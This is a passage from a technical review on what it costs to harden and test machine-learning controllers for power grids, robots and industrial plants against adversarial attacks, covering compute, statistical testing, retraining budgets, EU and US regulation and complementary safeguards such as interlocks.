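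Ten episodes give only a rough estimate of how often a grid will black out. If the true rate were 20% per episode, all ten would still finish without a blackout 11% of the time. Ten episodes without a blackout rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 26%. Pan, Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three trained controllers, but on the same ten scenarios, so the repetitions add little information about other days.

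An operator would need 299 episodes without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%, but even a 1% rate would mean a blackout about every 300 days. Ruling out more than one blackout in ten years would take about 3,650 episodes without a failure, or 3.2 million simulation steps.

The hardened controller was also far from safe under attack, lasting an average of 333 steps, or about 28 hours, against the learned adversary. The researchers do not describe training a new adversary against it, which might have shortened that time.

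Operators might reduce the computation needed by reusing one adversary on several controllers. An adversary trained against the winning controller also cut the time another team's controller ran from 451 steps to 98, probably because some lines are critical whichever controller runs the grid. The adversary has to be trained against a strong controller, though, since one trained against a weak controller left the other team's controller running for 409 steps.

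### Training times with faster simulators

Until recently, most grid simulators ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) while the policy trained on a GPU. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs the simulator on the GPU too. It rewrites the power-flow calculation as operations on fixed-size arrays, so the GPU can process many grids at once without waiting for the CPU. The table compares it with the faster of two CPU-based versions on the same workstation. None of these runs included an inner attack.

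| Task | Buses | Environment steps | GPU simulator | CPU simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding by five generating companies | 5 | 5 million | 67 seconds | 2.7 hours |
| Adjusting demand | 33 | 3 million | 32 seconds | 28 minutes |
| Scheduling 54 generators | 118 | 20 million | 8.6 minutes | 3.0 hours |
| Twelve controllers for batteries, solar panels and demand | 141 | 10 million | 79 seconds | 16.6 hours |

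The 118-bus speed-up may be larger than it looks. Both CPU versions stopped within a second of three hours, which suggests a time limit.

With the CPU simulator, a million steps took 11 times as long on the 141-bus grid as on the 33-bus grid, but with the GPU simulator they took slightly less time on the larger grid. At these sizes, simulation time therefore depends more on whether the simulator runs on a CPU or a GPU than on the number of buses.

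If an adversary needed as many steps as the controllers, hardening the twelve controllers would take under three minutes with the GPU simulator, compared with 33 hours with the CPU one. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 adversaries to test each robot controller. Testing a grid controller with that many, at 10 million steps each, would take about two days with the GPU simulator and more than four years with the CPU one.

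A controller trained with faster simulation can still perform poorly. On the 118-bus grid, ordinary PPO overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations even with no opponent. A version that penalised violations reduced this to 6%, but raised operating costs from £1.58 million to £3.50 million a day.

Marchesini and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained controllers in CPU simulation with a limit of 48 hours per run. The best controller kept a 14-bus grid running for 99% of a month. The best result fell to 29% on a grid with 36 substations and a random opponent. With 118 substations, it was 19% without an opponent and 28% on a version with an opponent and batteries. Training runs on larger grids probably also completed fewer steps within the time limit. Until ordinary training produces controllers that can run these larger grids for a month, there is little nominal performance for hardening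 to preserve.

### Attacks on voltage readings

Harmful false sensor readings are easier to search for than harmful line outages, because disconnecting a line is a yes-or-no choice with no gradient to follow. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) hardened a controller for a 123-bus local network with 20 solar installations, using a PGD attack that changed voltage readings by up to 10% of the normal value. Each gradient step adjusts every reading at once, so the number of steps need not grow with the grid.

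Training ran for 9,000 episodes of 24 steps. After the first 1,000 episodes, attacks occurred with a probability of one half. The paper gives no training times, but counting passes, as before, gives an estimate. An ordinary update of this type of controller takes about as much arithmetic as five forward passes, and a 20-step attack adds the equivalent of 40 more. If each attack covers a whole batch and about 44% of updates include one, the network's computation rises to about 4.6 times the ordinary amount. The simulator's computation stays the same.

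Under PGD, the ordinary controller's reward fell from −7.11 to −19.96, with 5,437 voltage violations in 50 test episodes. The PGD-trained controller scored −8.49 with no violations. A controller trained on one-step FGSM attacks still had 257 violations, so training on the longer attack gave better protection. Adversarial training also slightly raised the reward without an attack, to −6.73. The test used only three basic demand profiles, and the attack could generate readings that would not occur in a real network.

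### Many actions and many controllers

The number of switching actions depends heavily on the largest substation. For a substation with two busbars, Marchesini and colleagues give the number of configurations as

$$2^{\,n_{\text{lines}}+n_{\text{gen}}+n_{\text{load}}-1}-2^{\,n_{\text{gen}}+n_{\text{load}}}-1$$

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 configurations. Each additional line roughly doubles the number, and one substation in the larger grids has more than 65,000. The 36-substation grid therefore has about 67,000 actions in total, and the 118-substation grid has only about 73,000.

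Dividing the work among several controllers gives each one fewer actions to choose from. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigned one controller to each line and added a manager, for a total of 21 on a 14-bus grid. The same design would need 187 on the grid with 186 lines. All of them learn at once, so each must adapt to changes in the others' behavior, and a learning adversary would add another source of change.

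*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) reports that current multi-controller methods struggle with partial information and long runs. Pan, Liu and colleagues report that training and evaluating the methods in that benchmark took roughly 120,000 CPU-hours, or nearly 14 years on a single processor core.

### What the remedies give up

Engineers can speed up training with a surrogate, a model that approximates the power flow. The simplest is the DC approximation, which makes the equations linear by ignoring line resistance and differences in voltage magnitude. Öz and colleagues put its typical error at around 20%, so a line that appears to be at 90% of its capacity could be at 108%. Engineers also cannot use it to train a voltage controller, because it leaves out the voltage differences the controller has to manage. The approximation accounts for some of the GPU simulator's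 speed on the 118-bus grid.

A surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate the simulator, is also fast, but its predictions can break physical laws and become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. Adversarial training makes this weakness worse because the adversary looks for states in which the controller does badly, and the surrogate will be wrong about some of them. An engineer would therefore need to rerun the worst attacks in a full simulator.

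Öz and colleagues keep the full power-flow equations and solve them by gradient descent on a GPU. Solving several cases together made each power flow on the 9,241-bus grid about four times faster. Newton-Raphson was still faster for a single case, and the new method's accuracy was between that of Newton-Raphson and the DC approximation.

Some restrictions on the opponent reduce the number of possible attacks much more than others. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the opponent can cut up to three lines at a time on a 118-bus grid, with at most one in each of three areas. If each area had 62 attackable lines, the area rule would reduce the number of possible attacks from about 1.07 million to about 250,000. Without the area rule, letting the opponent cut up to three lines from a fixed set of ten would leave 176.

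Pan, Lee and colleagues excluded from training any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout, since no controller could learn from such a loss. That made training possible, but the controller gets no practice with the excluded lines, which an intruder would probably choose to attack. Protecting them requires spare capacity or physical security.

A curriculum starts with an easier task and makes it harder during training. Chung and Zhang delayed their attacks to make the early training easier, and Marchesini and colleagues provide action lists that grow from 50 entries to the full set. They used 72 hours of simulation to rank the actions by how long the grid survived under normal conditions. A short list may therefore leave out a switching action that is useful only in an emergency, and adversarial training cannot teach a controller to use an action that is not on its list.

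## Deployment: running, testing and retraining a hardened model

Adversarial training doesn't slow a model's decisions unless the hardened network has to be larger. After deployment, the owner mainly pays for testing the model, and for repeating the training and tests whenever the model changes. Some other defences add computation to every decision, which can make them too slow for a robot or plant controller.

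### Time per decision

A controller must finish each decision within its control cycle. Motor controllers often run about once a millisecond, while walking policies and many plant controllers have 10 to 50 milliseconds per decision. The power-grid controllers in Grid2Op act every five minutes, so a network that takes two or three milliseconds is easily fast enough for them.

Published timings of hardened networks on embedded computers are scarce. *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Reza Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) timed an image classifier on three data-centre GPUs. The slower GPUs took a few milliseconds longer, a difference the researchers thought users were unlikely to notice. But a few milliseconds is longer than a motor-control cycle, and a robot's onboard computer is usually slower than a data-centre GPU.

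The following hypothetical estimate assumes an onboard computer that sustains 2 trillion operations a second. It also assumes that each network divides a camera image into 256 squares and uses two operations per parameter for each square. The parameter counts come from two vision transformers that Lechner and colleagues trained on gestures, ViT-Small (22 million) and ViT-Large (304 million).

| Work for each decision | Operations | Time |
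|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, ordinary or hardened | 11 billion | 6 ms |
| ViT-Large, ordinary or hardened | 156 billion | 78 ms |
| ViT-Small with input purification in ten steps | 124 billion | 62 ms |
| ViT-Small with a ten-step attack on each input | 237 billion | 118 ms |
| ViT-Small with randomised smoothing, 100 copies | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 s |
| ViT-Small with randomised smoothing, 10,000 copies | 113 trillion | 56 s |

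Input purification cleans each image before the classifier receives it, for example with a generative model that adds noise and then removes it in several steps. The estimate assumes each step takes as much arithmetic as one pass through ViT-Small. The ten-step attack is the run-time check that Marro and Lombardi proposed.

Only the smaller network without extra defences fits into a 50-millisecond cycle, and nothing in the table fits into a one-millisecond cycle. ViT-Large, the most robust gesture network that Lechner and colleagues trained, would be too slow for a 50-millisecond cycle. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel about 8 centimetres while ViT-Large processed an image, compared with less than one centimetre for ViT-Small.

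Engineers can run the vision network less often than the motor controller, which uses the latest result. This works when a short delay is harmless, as it may be for a stop gesture from someone standing a metre away. A smaller network trained for longer can also recover some of the robustness of a larger one. Adversarial fine-tuning of a model such as OpenVLA doesn't change its size, so the robot acts as quickly as before.

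The estimate counts only arithmetic, but capturing the image and moving data through memory also take time. A controller must make even its slowest decision within a set time, so the team has to time the finished model on the machine's own computer while other software is running.

### Cheaper, lower-precision hardware

Meyers and colleagues also compared GPU costs by training one type of image classifier on three sets of small images, using 1,000 combinations of training settings for each GPU and dataset. One GPU, the Nvidia L4, is designed for running trained models and works with fewer bits per number. It cost $0.81 an hour to rent in December 2023, compared with $2.55 for the older V100. Its maximum power was 72 watts, compared with 250 watts for the V100.

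Accuracy was about the same on all the GPUs. Meyers and colleagues conclude that the L4 gave 20% more robustness at 75% lower cost, although the hourly prices they list differ by only 68%. They measure robustness by survival time, which is roughly how long an attack takes to cause a wrong classification. A longer survival time is of little use here, because FGSM reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on every GPU.

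The chip may not have caused the difference either, because the researchers also tried feature squeezing on the L4, a defence that reduces the number of bits in each input value. They did not test adversarial training, so the study gives no evidence that low-precision hardware makes a hardened network more robust.

The L4 costs less to rent for a job only if the job takes less than 3.1 times as long as on the V100. Its memory transfers data at a third of the V100's speed, so a training job limited by memory speed might cost almost as much on either. An engineer can compare the costs by timing a few hundred training steps on each.

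Lower precision can also help a robot make each decision faster. But converting a finished network to 8-bit numbers slightly changes its outputs, so the team should test both the original and the converted version against attacks.

### A retraining budget

An attack detector needs retraining as its plant changes. Suppose a company runs 40 plants, each with its own detector, and retrains every detector once a month. If ordinary training takes 2 GPU-hours, the company needs

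$$2\times 12\times 40 = 960 \text{ GPU-hours a year}$$

If adversarial training takes nine times as much compute, as it did for Bartoldson and colleagues' image networks, the total rises to 8,640. The table uses Meyers and colleagues' rental prices and assumes that training takes equally long on both GPUs.

| Training | GPU-hours a year | Rent, L4 | Rent, V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 960 | $780 | $2,450 |
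| Adversarial | 8,640 | $7,000 | $22,000 |

A single GPU running almost all year could do all the adversarial training. At the L4 price, hardening adds about $156 per plant per year.

Staff time is likely to cost much more. The company produces 480 new models a year, so if an engineer spends one day checking each, the work would take more than two full-time engineers. Ordinary detectors need checking too, but engineers also have to test a hardened one against new attacks computed against its latest weights, because an update can improve accuracy on recent data and still make the model less robust.

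Testing robot controllers can take much more computation. Andam and colleagues used 8,292 CPU-hours per robot to test six controllers, or about 1,400 per controller. Testing one controller every month would take about 16,600 CPU-hours a year. A company whose identical robots share one controller needs to run the test only once per update, but a company with 40 different plants would have to run it 40 times.

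The company could save computation and staff time by retraining only when a plant changes or its detector's errors increase. It could also update the existing detector with a mixture of old and new data, as Evo-Defender does, instead of retraining from random weights. The tests would still have to cover old attacks, because the update could make the detector worse at detecting them.

### Three million trials without a failure

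Safety engineers often need evidence that failures are very rare. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}$$

For a failure rate of one in a million, this requires about three million trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. How long the trials take depends on what each one involves:

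| Trial | Time per trial | Time for three million |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small classifies a recorded image | 6 ms | 4.7 hours |
| ViT-Small faces a ten-step attack on a recorded image | 118 ms | 4.1 days |
| A robot carries out a short physical task | 10 s | 347 days |
| A chemical plant runs under one attack | 5 hours | 1,700 years |

The first two rows use the hypothetical onboard computer, and the last uses the shortest attack runs in the Evo-Defender experiments. A team that retrained its robot every month would need 12 robots working day and night to finish the physical trials before the next update.

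Retraining changes the model's weights, so earlier trials do not establish the new version's failure rate. For a classifier, the team can run the new version on the same recorded images, which takes hours. The images must still match current conditions, and the team must not have used them to choose training settings. For a controller, recorded data are not enough, so the team has to repeat its trials in a simulator or on the machine.

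Consecutive video frames do not count as independent trials, and three million of them at 30 frames a second would cover only 28 hours.

A failure rate per decision can also make a system seem safer than it is. At 20 decisions a second, a robot makes a million decisions in 14 hours, so a rate of one in a million would mean more than one wrong decision a day. Many wrong decisions are harmless, so IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, sets its targets for continuously operating systems in dangerous failures per hour. The second of its four safety levels requires fewer than one per million hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years on one machine.

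Tests on randomly drawn inputs can understate the risk from deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses inputs that make the model fail. A network may classify a million ordinary images correctly even though an attacker could alter most of them to make it fail. Robust accuracy under a strong attack measures that risk better, but it is far below the levels that safety engineers expect. Lechner and colleagues' best gesture network misclassified about 10% of attacked images, 100,000 times the rate of one in a million.

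Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports a similar gap for eight other defences, including noise, smoothing of the input image and confidence thresholds. Improvements were rare and small, all the defences reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and failure rates were several orders of magnitude too high for safety-critical standards. The experiments did not include adversarial training, which generally protects better than these methods but has not closed the gap either.

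Meyers and colleagues propose testing with fewer samples. They attack 100 images in each of ten random divisions of a dataset, record how long the attacks take, and fit a curve for the probability that a model survives for a given time. Engineers use similar curves to predict when mechanical parts will wear out. The method also gives a simple score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{training time per sample}}{\text{expected time for an attack to succeed}}$$

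A score above 1 means that an attack takes less computation per sample than training did, and the researchers recommend rejecting such a model. In their experiments, attacks usually took less time than training, and about the same time in the best case for the defender. The attacks also needed only 100 images, compared with tens of thousands for training.

This test can quickly rule out weak candidates. It cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million, because its predicted probabilities are off by about one percentage point on average, 10,000 times that rate. The score also doesn't account for how hard it is for an attacker to obtain the model or reach the machine.

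Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of repeated trials, could give stronger evidence. However, NIST, the US standards agency, says few organisations have adopted it for machine learning because of its high cost, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*.

### What companies do in practice

Surveys suggest that many companies have paid little attention to attacks on their models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks. The organisations worried most about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Adversarial training against altered inputs does not address this.

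*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later survey of people who build machine-learning systems, found that real attacks happen, including poisoning and altered inputs, but are less common than ordinary security breaches. A company with a limited security budget may therefore have good reason to fix its passwords and network access first.

More recent evidence is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in cybersecurity tended to worry more about attacks on models, whereas experience in machine learning made no clear difference. With six statistical tests on only 12 people, some of the links could be due to chance. Four of the eight who had worked with neural networks saw possible security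 problems in the type most often used for images.

These surveys cover machine learning in general and don't report how many robots or plants run adversarially trained models. Published research also seems to lack field data on such models. To judge whether hardening is worthwhile, an operator would need records of false alarms, unplanned stops, successful attacks and staff hours spent on retraining at similar sites with and without it. Real attacks are rare and companies have reasons to keep them secret, so even a large operator might wait years for a useful comparison. Data on false alarms and staff time would be much easier to collect.

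### Standards and law

The European Union's AI Act does not specifically require adversarial training. Its robustness rule (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to include measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a separate safety system could meet part of the requirement without changing the model. Nolte, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identifies shortcomings in these provisions that future standards and measurement methods would have to address.

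As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The new timetable is:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the current Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to listed uses of AI, including in critical infrastructure |
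| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI safety components in other regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements for machinery apply under the Machinery Regulation |

The rules for critical infrastructure were originally due on 2 August 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes.

Robot makers will mostly deal with the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules and directed the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives examples of affected systems, such as a camera system that detects people or a device that prevents collisions. There are no harmonised standards for AI under that regulation yet, but until there are, manufacturers may use relevant ones written for the AI Act. A model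 used only for quality control or to improve performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

Retraining could also have legal consequences. High-risk systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption does not mention retraining. Updating the same network with new data seems less likely to count as a significant change than replacing it with a larger hardened one, but an operator should settle this before starting monthly updates.

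The main US reference for plant security is NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). NIST started revising it in January 2026 and accepted comments until 23 February (NIST, *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026). Vassilev, who works on AI security at NIST, advises organisations to decide for each use whether accuracy or adversarial robustness matters more, since they cannot maximise both.

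In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance that directly covers AI in plants, but it is voluntary. The agencies note that international AI standards are mostly written for office and data-centre systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. They also advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants.

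### Other safeguards

In the hypothetical company with 40 plants, skipping adversarial training would save only $156 per plant per year at the L4 price, which wouldn't buy much other protection. The staff time for testing is worth more, and a company might put it to better use on other safeguards.

Domain randomisation is the closest substitute for adversarial training. It adds almost no computation to training and suits an operator who worries more about lighting or friction than about deliberate pixel changes. The team still has to test the trained model, for example to check that it uses colour.

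Run-time monitors check a model's inputs or outputs during operation. Simple rules like those at the SWaT water plant need very little computation, but an attacker can design readings that satisfy them. CISA recommends that operators also set limits at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and that staff compare AI outputs with readings from other sensors. False alarms from a monitor can cause unnecessary stops, so the budget should include them too.

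Securing the sensors prevents some attacks. If a camera cryptographically signs each frame, a device between the camera and the processor cannot alter the images undetected. Signing plant readings likewise protects them from an intruder on the network. Signatures do not help against a printed patch in front of the camera, a false GPS signal or an intruder who controls the sensor itself, because the system then signs false data. Adversarial training is most useful against these attacks, provided the attacks used in training resemble the real ones.

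A hard-wired interlock shuts down a machine when a simple physical condition is met, regardless of the neural network's output. On the person-following robot, a separate distance sensor could cut power to the motors when anything comes within 20 centimetres. Such an interlock needs no training data or GPU, and retraining the network does not affect it.

An interlock also reduces the amount of testing the model needs. Suppose an accident requires both the model and the interlock to fail, and the interlock fails at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, the model needs a failure rate of only one in 1,000 for the combined rate to reach one in a million. Testing for that rate takes about 3,000 trials instead of three million, or a little over eight hours of ten-second robot tests.

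The calculation fails if one attack can defeat both the interlock and the neural network. An interlock that uses the same laser scanner as the network provides little extra protection against false scans, so the interlock needs its own sensor and wiring. Interlocks also suit only machines that are safe when they stop. A wheeled robot can cut its motors safely, but a walking robot may fall over if it does, and shutting down a power grid causes a blackout.
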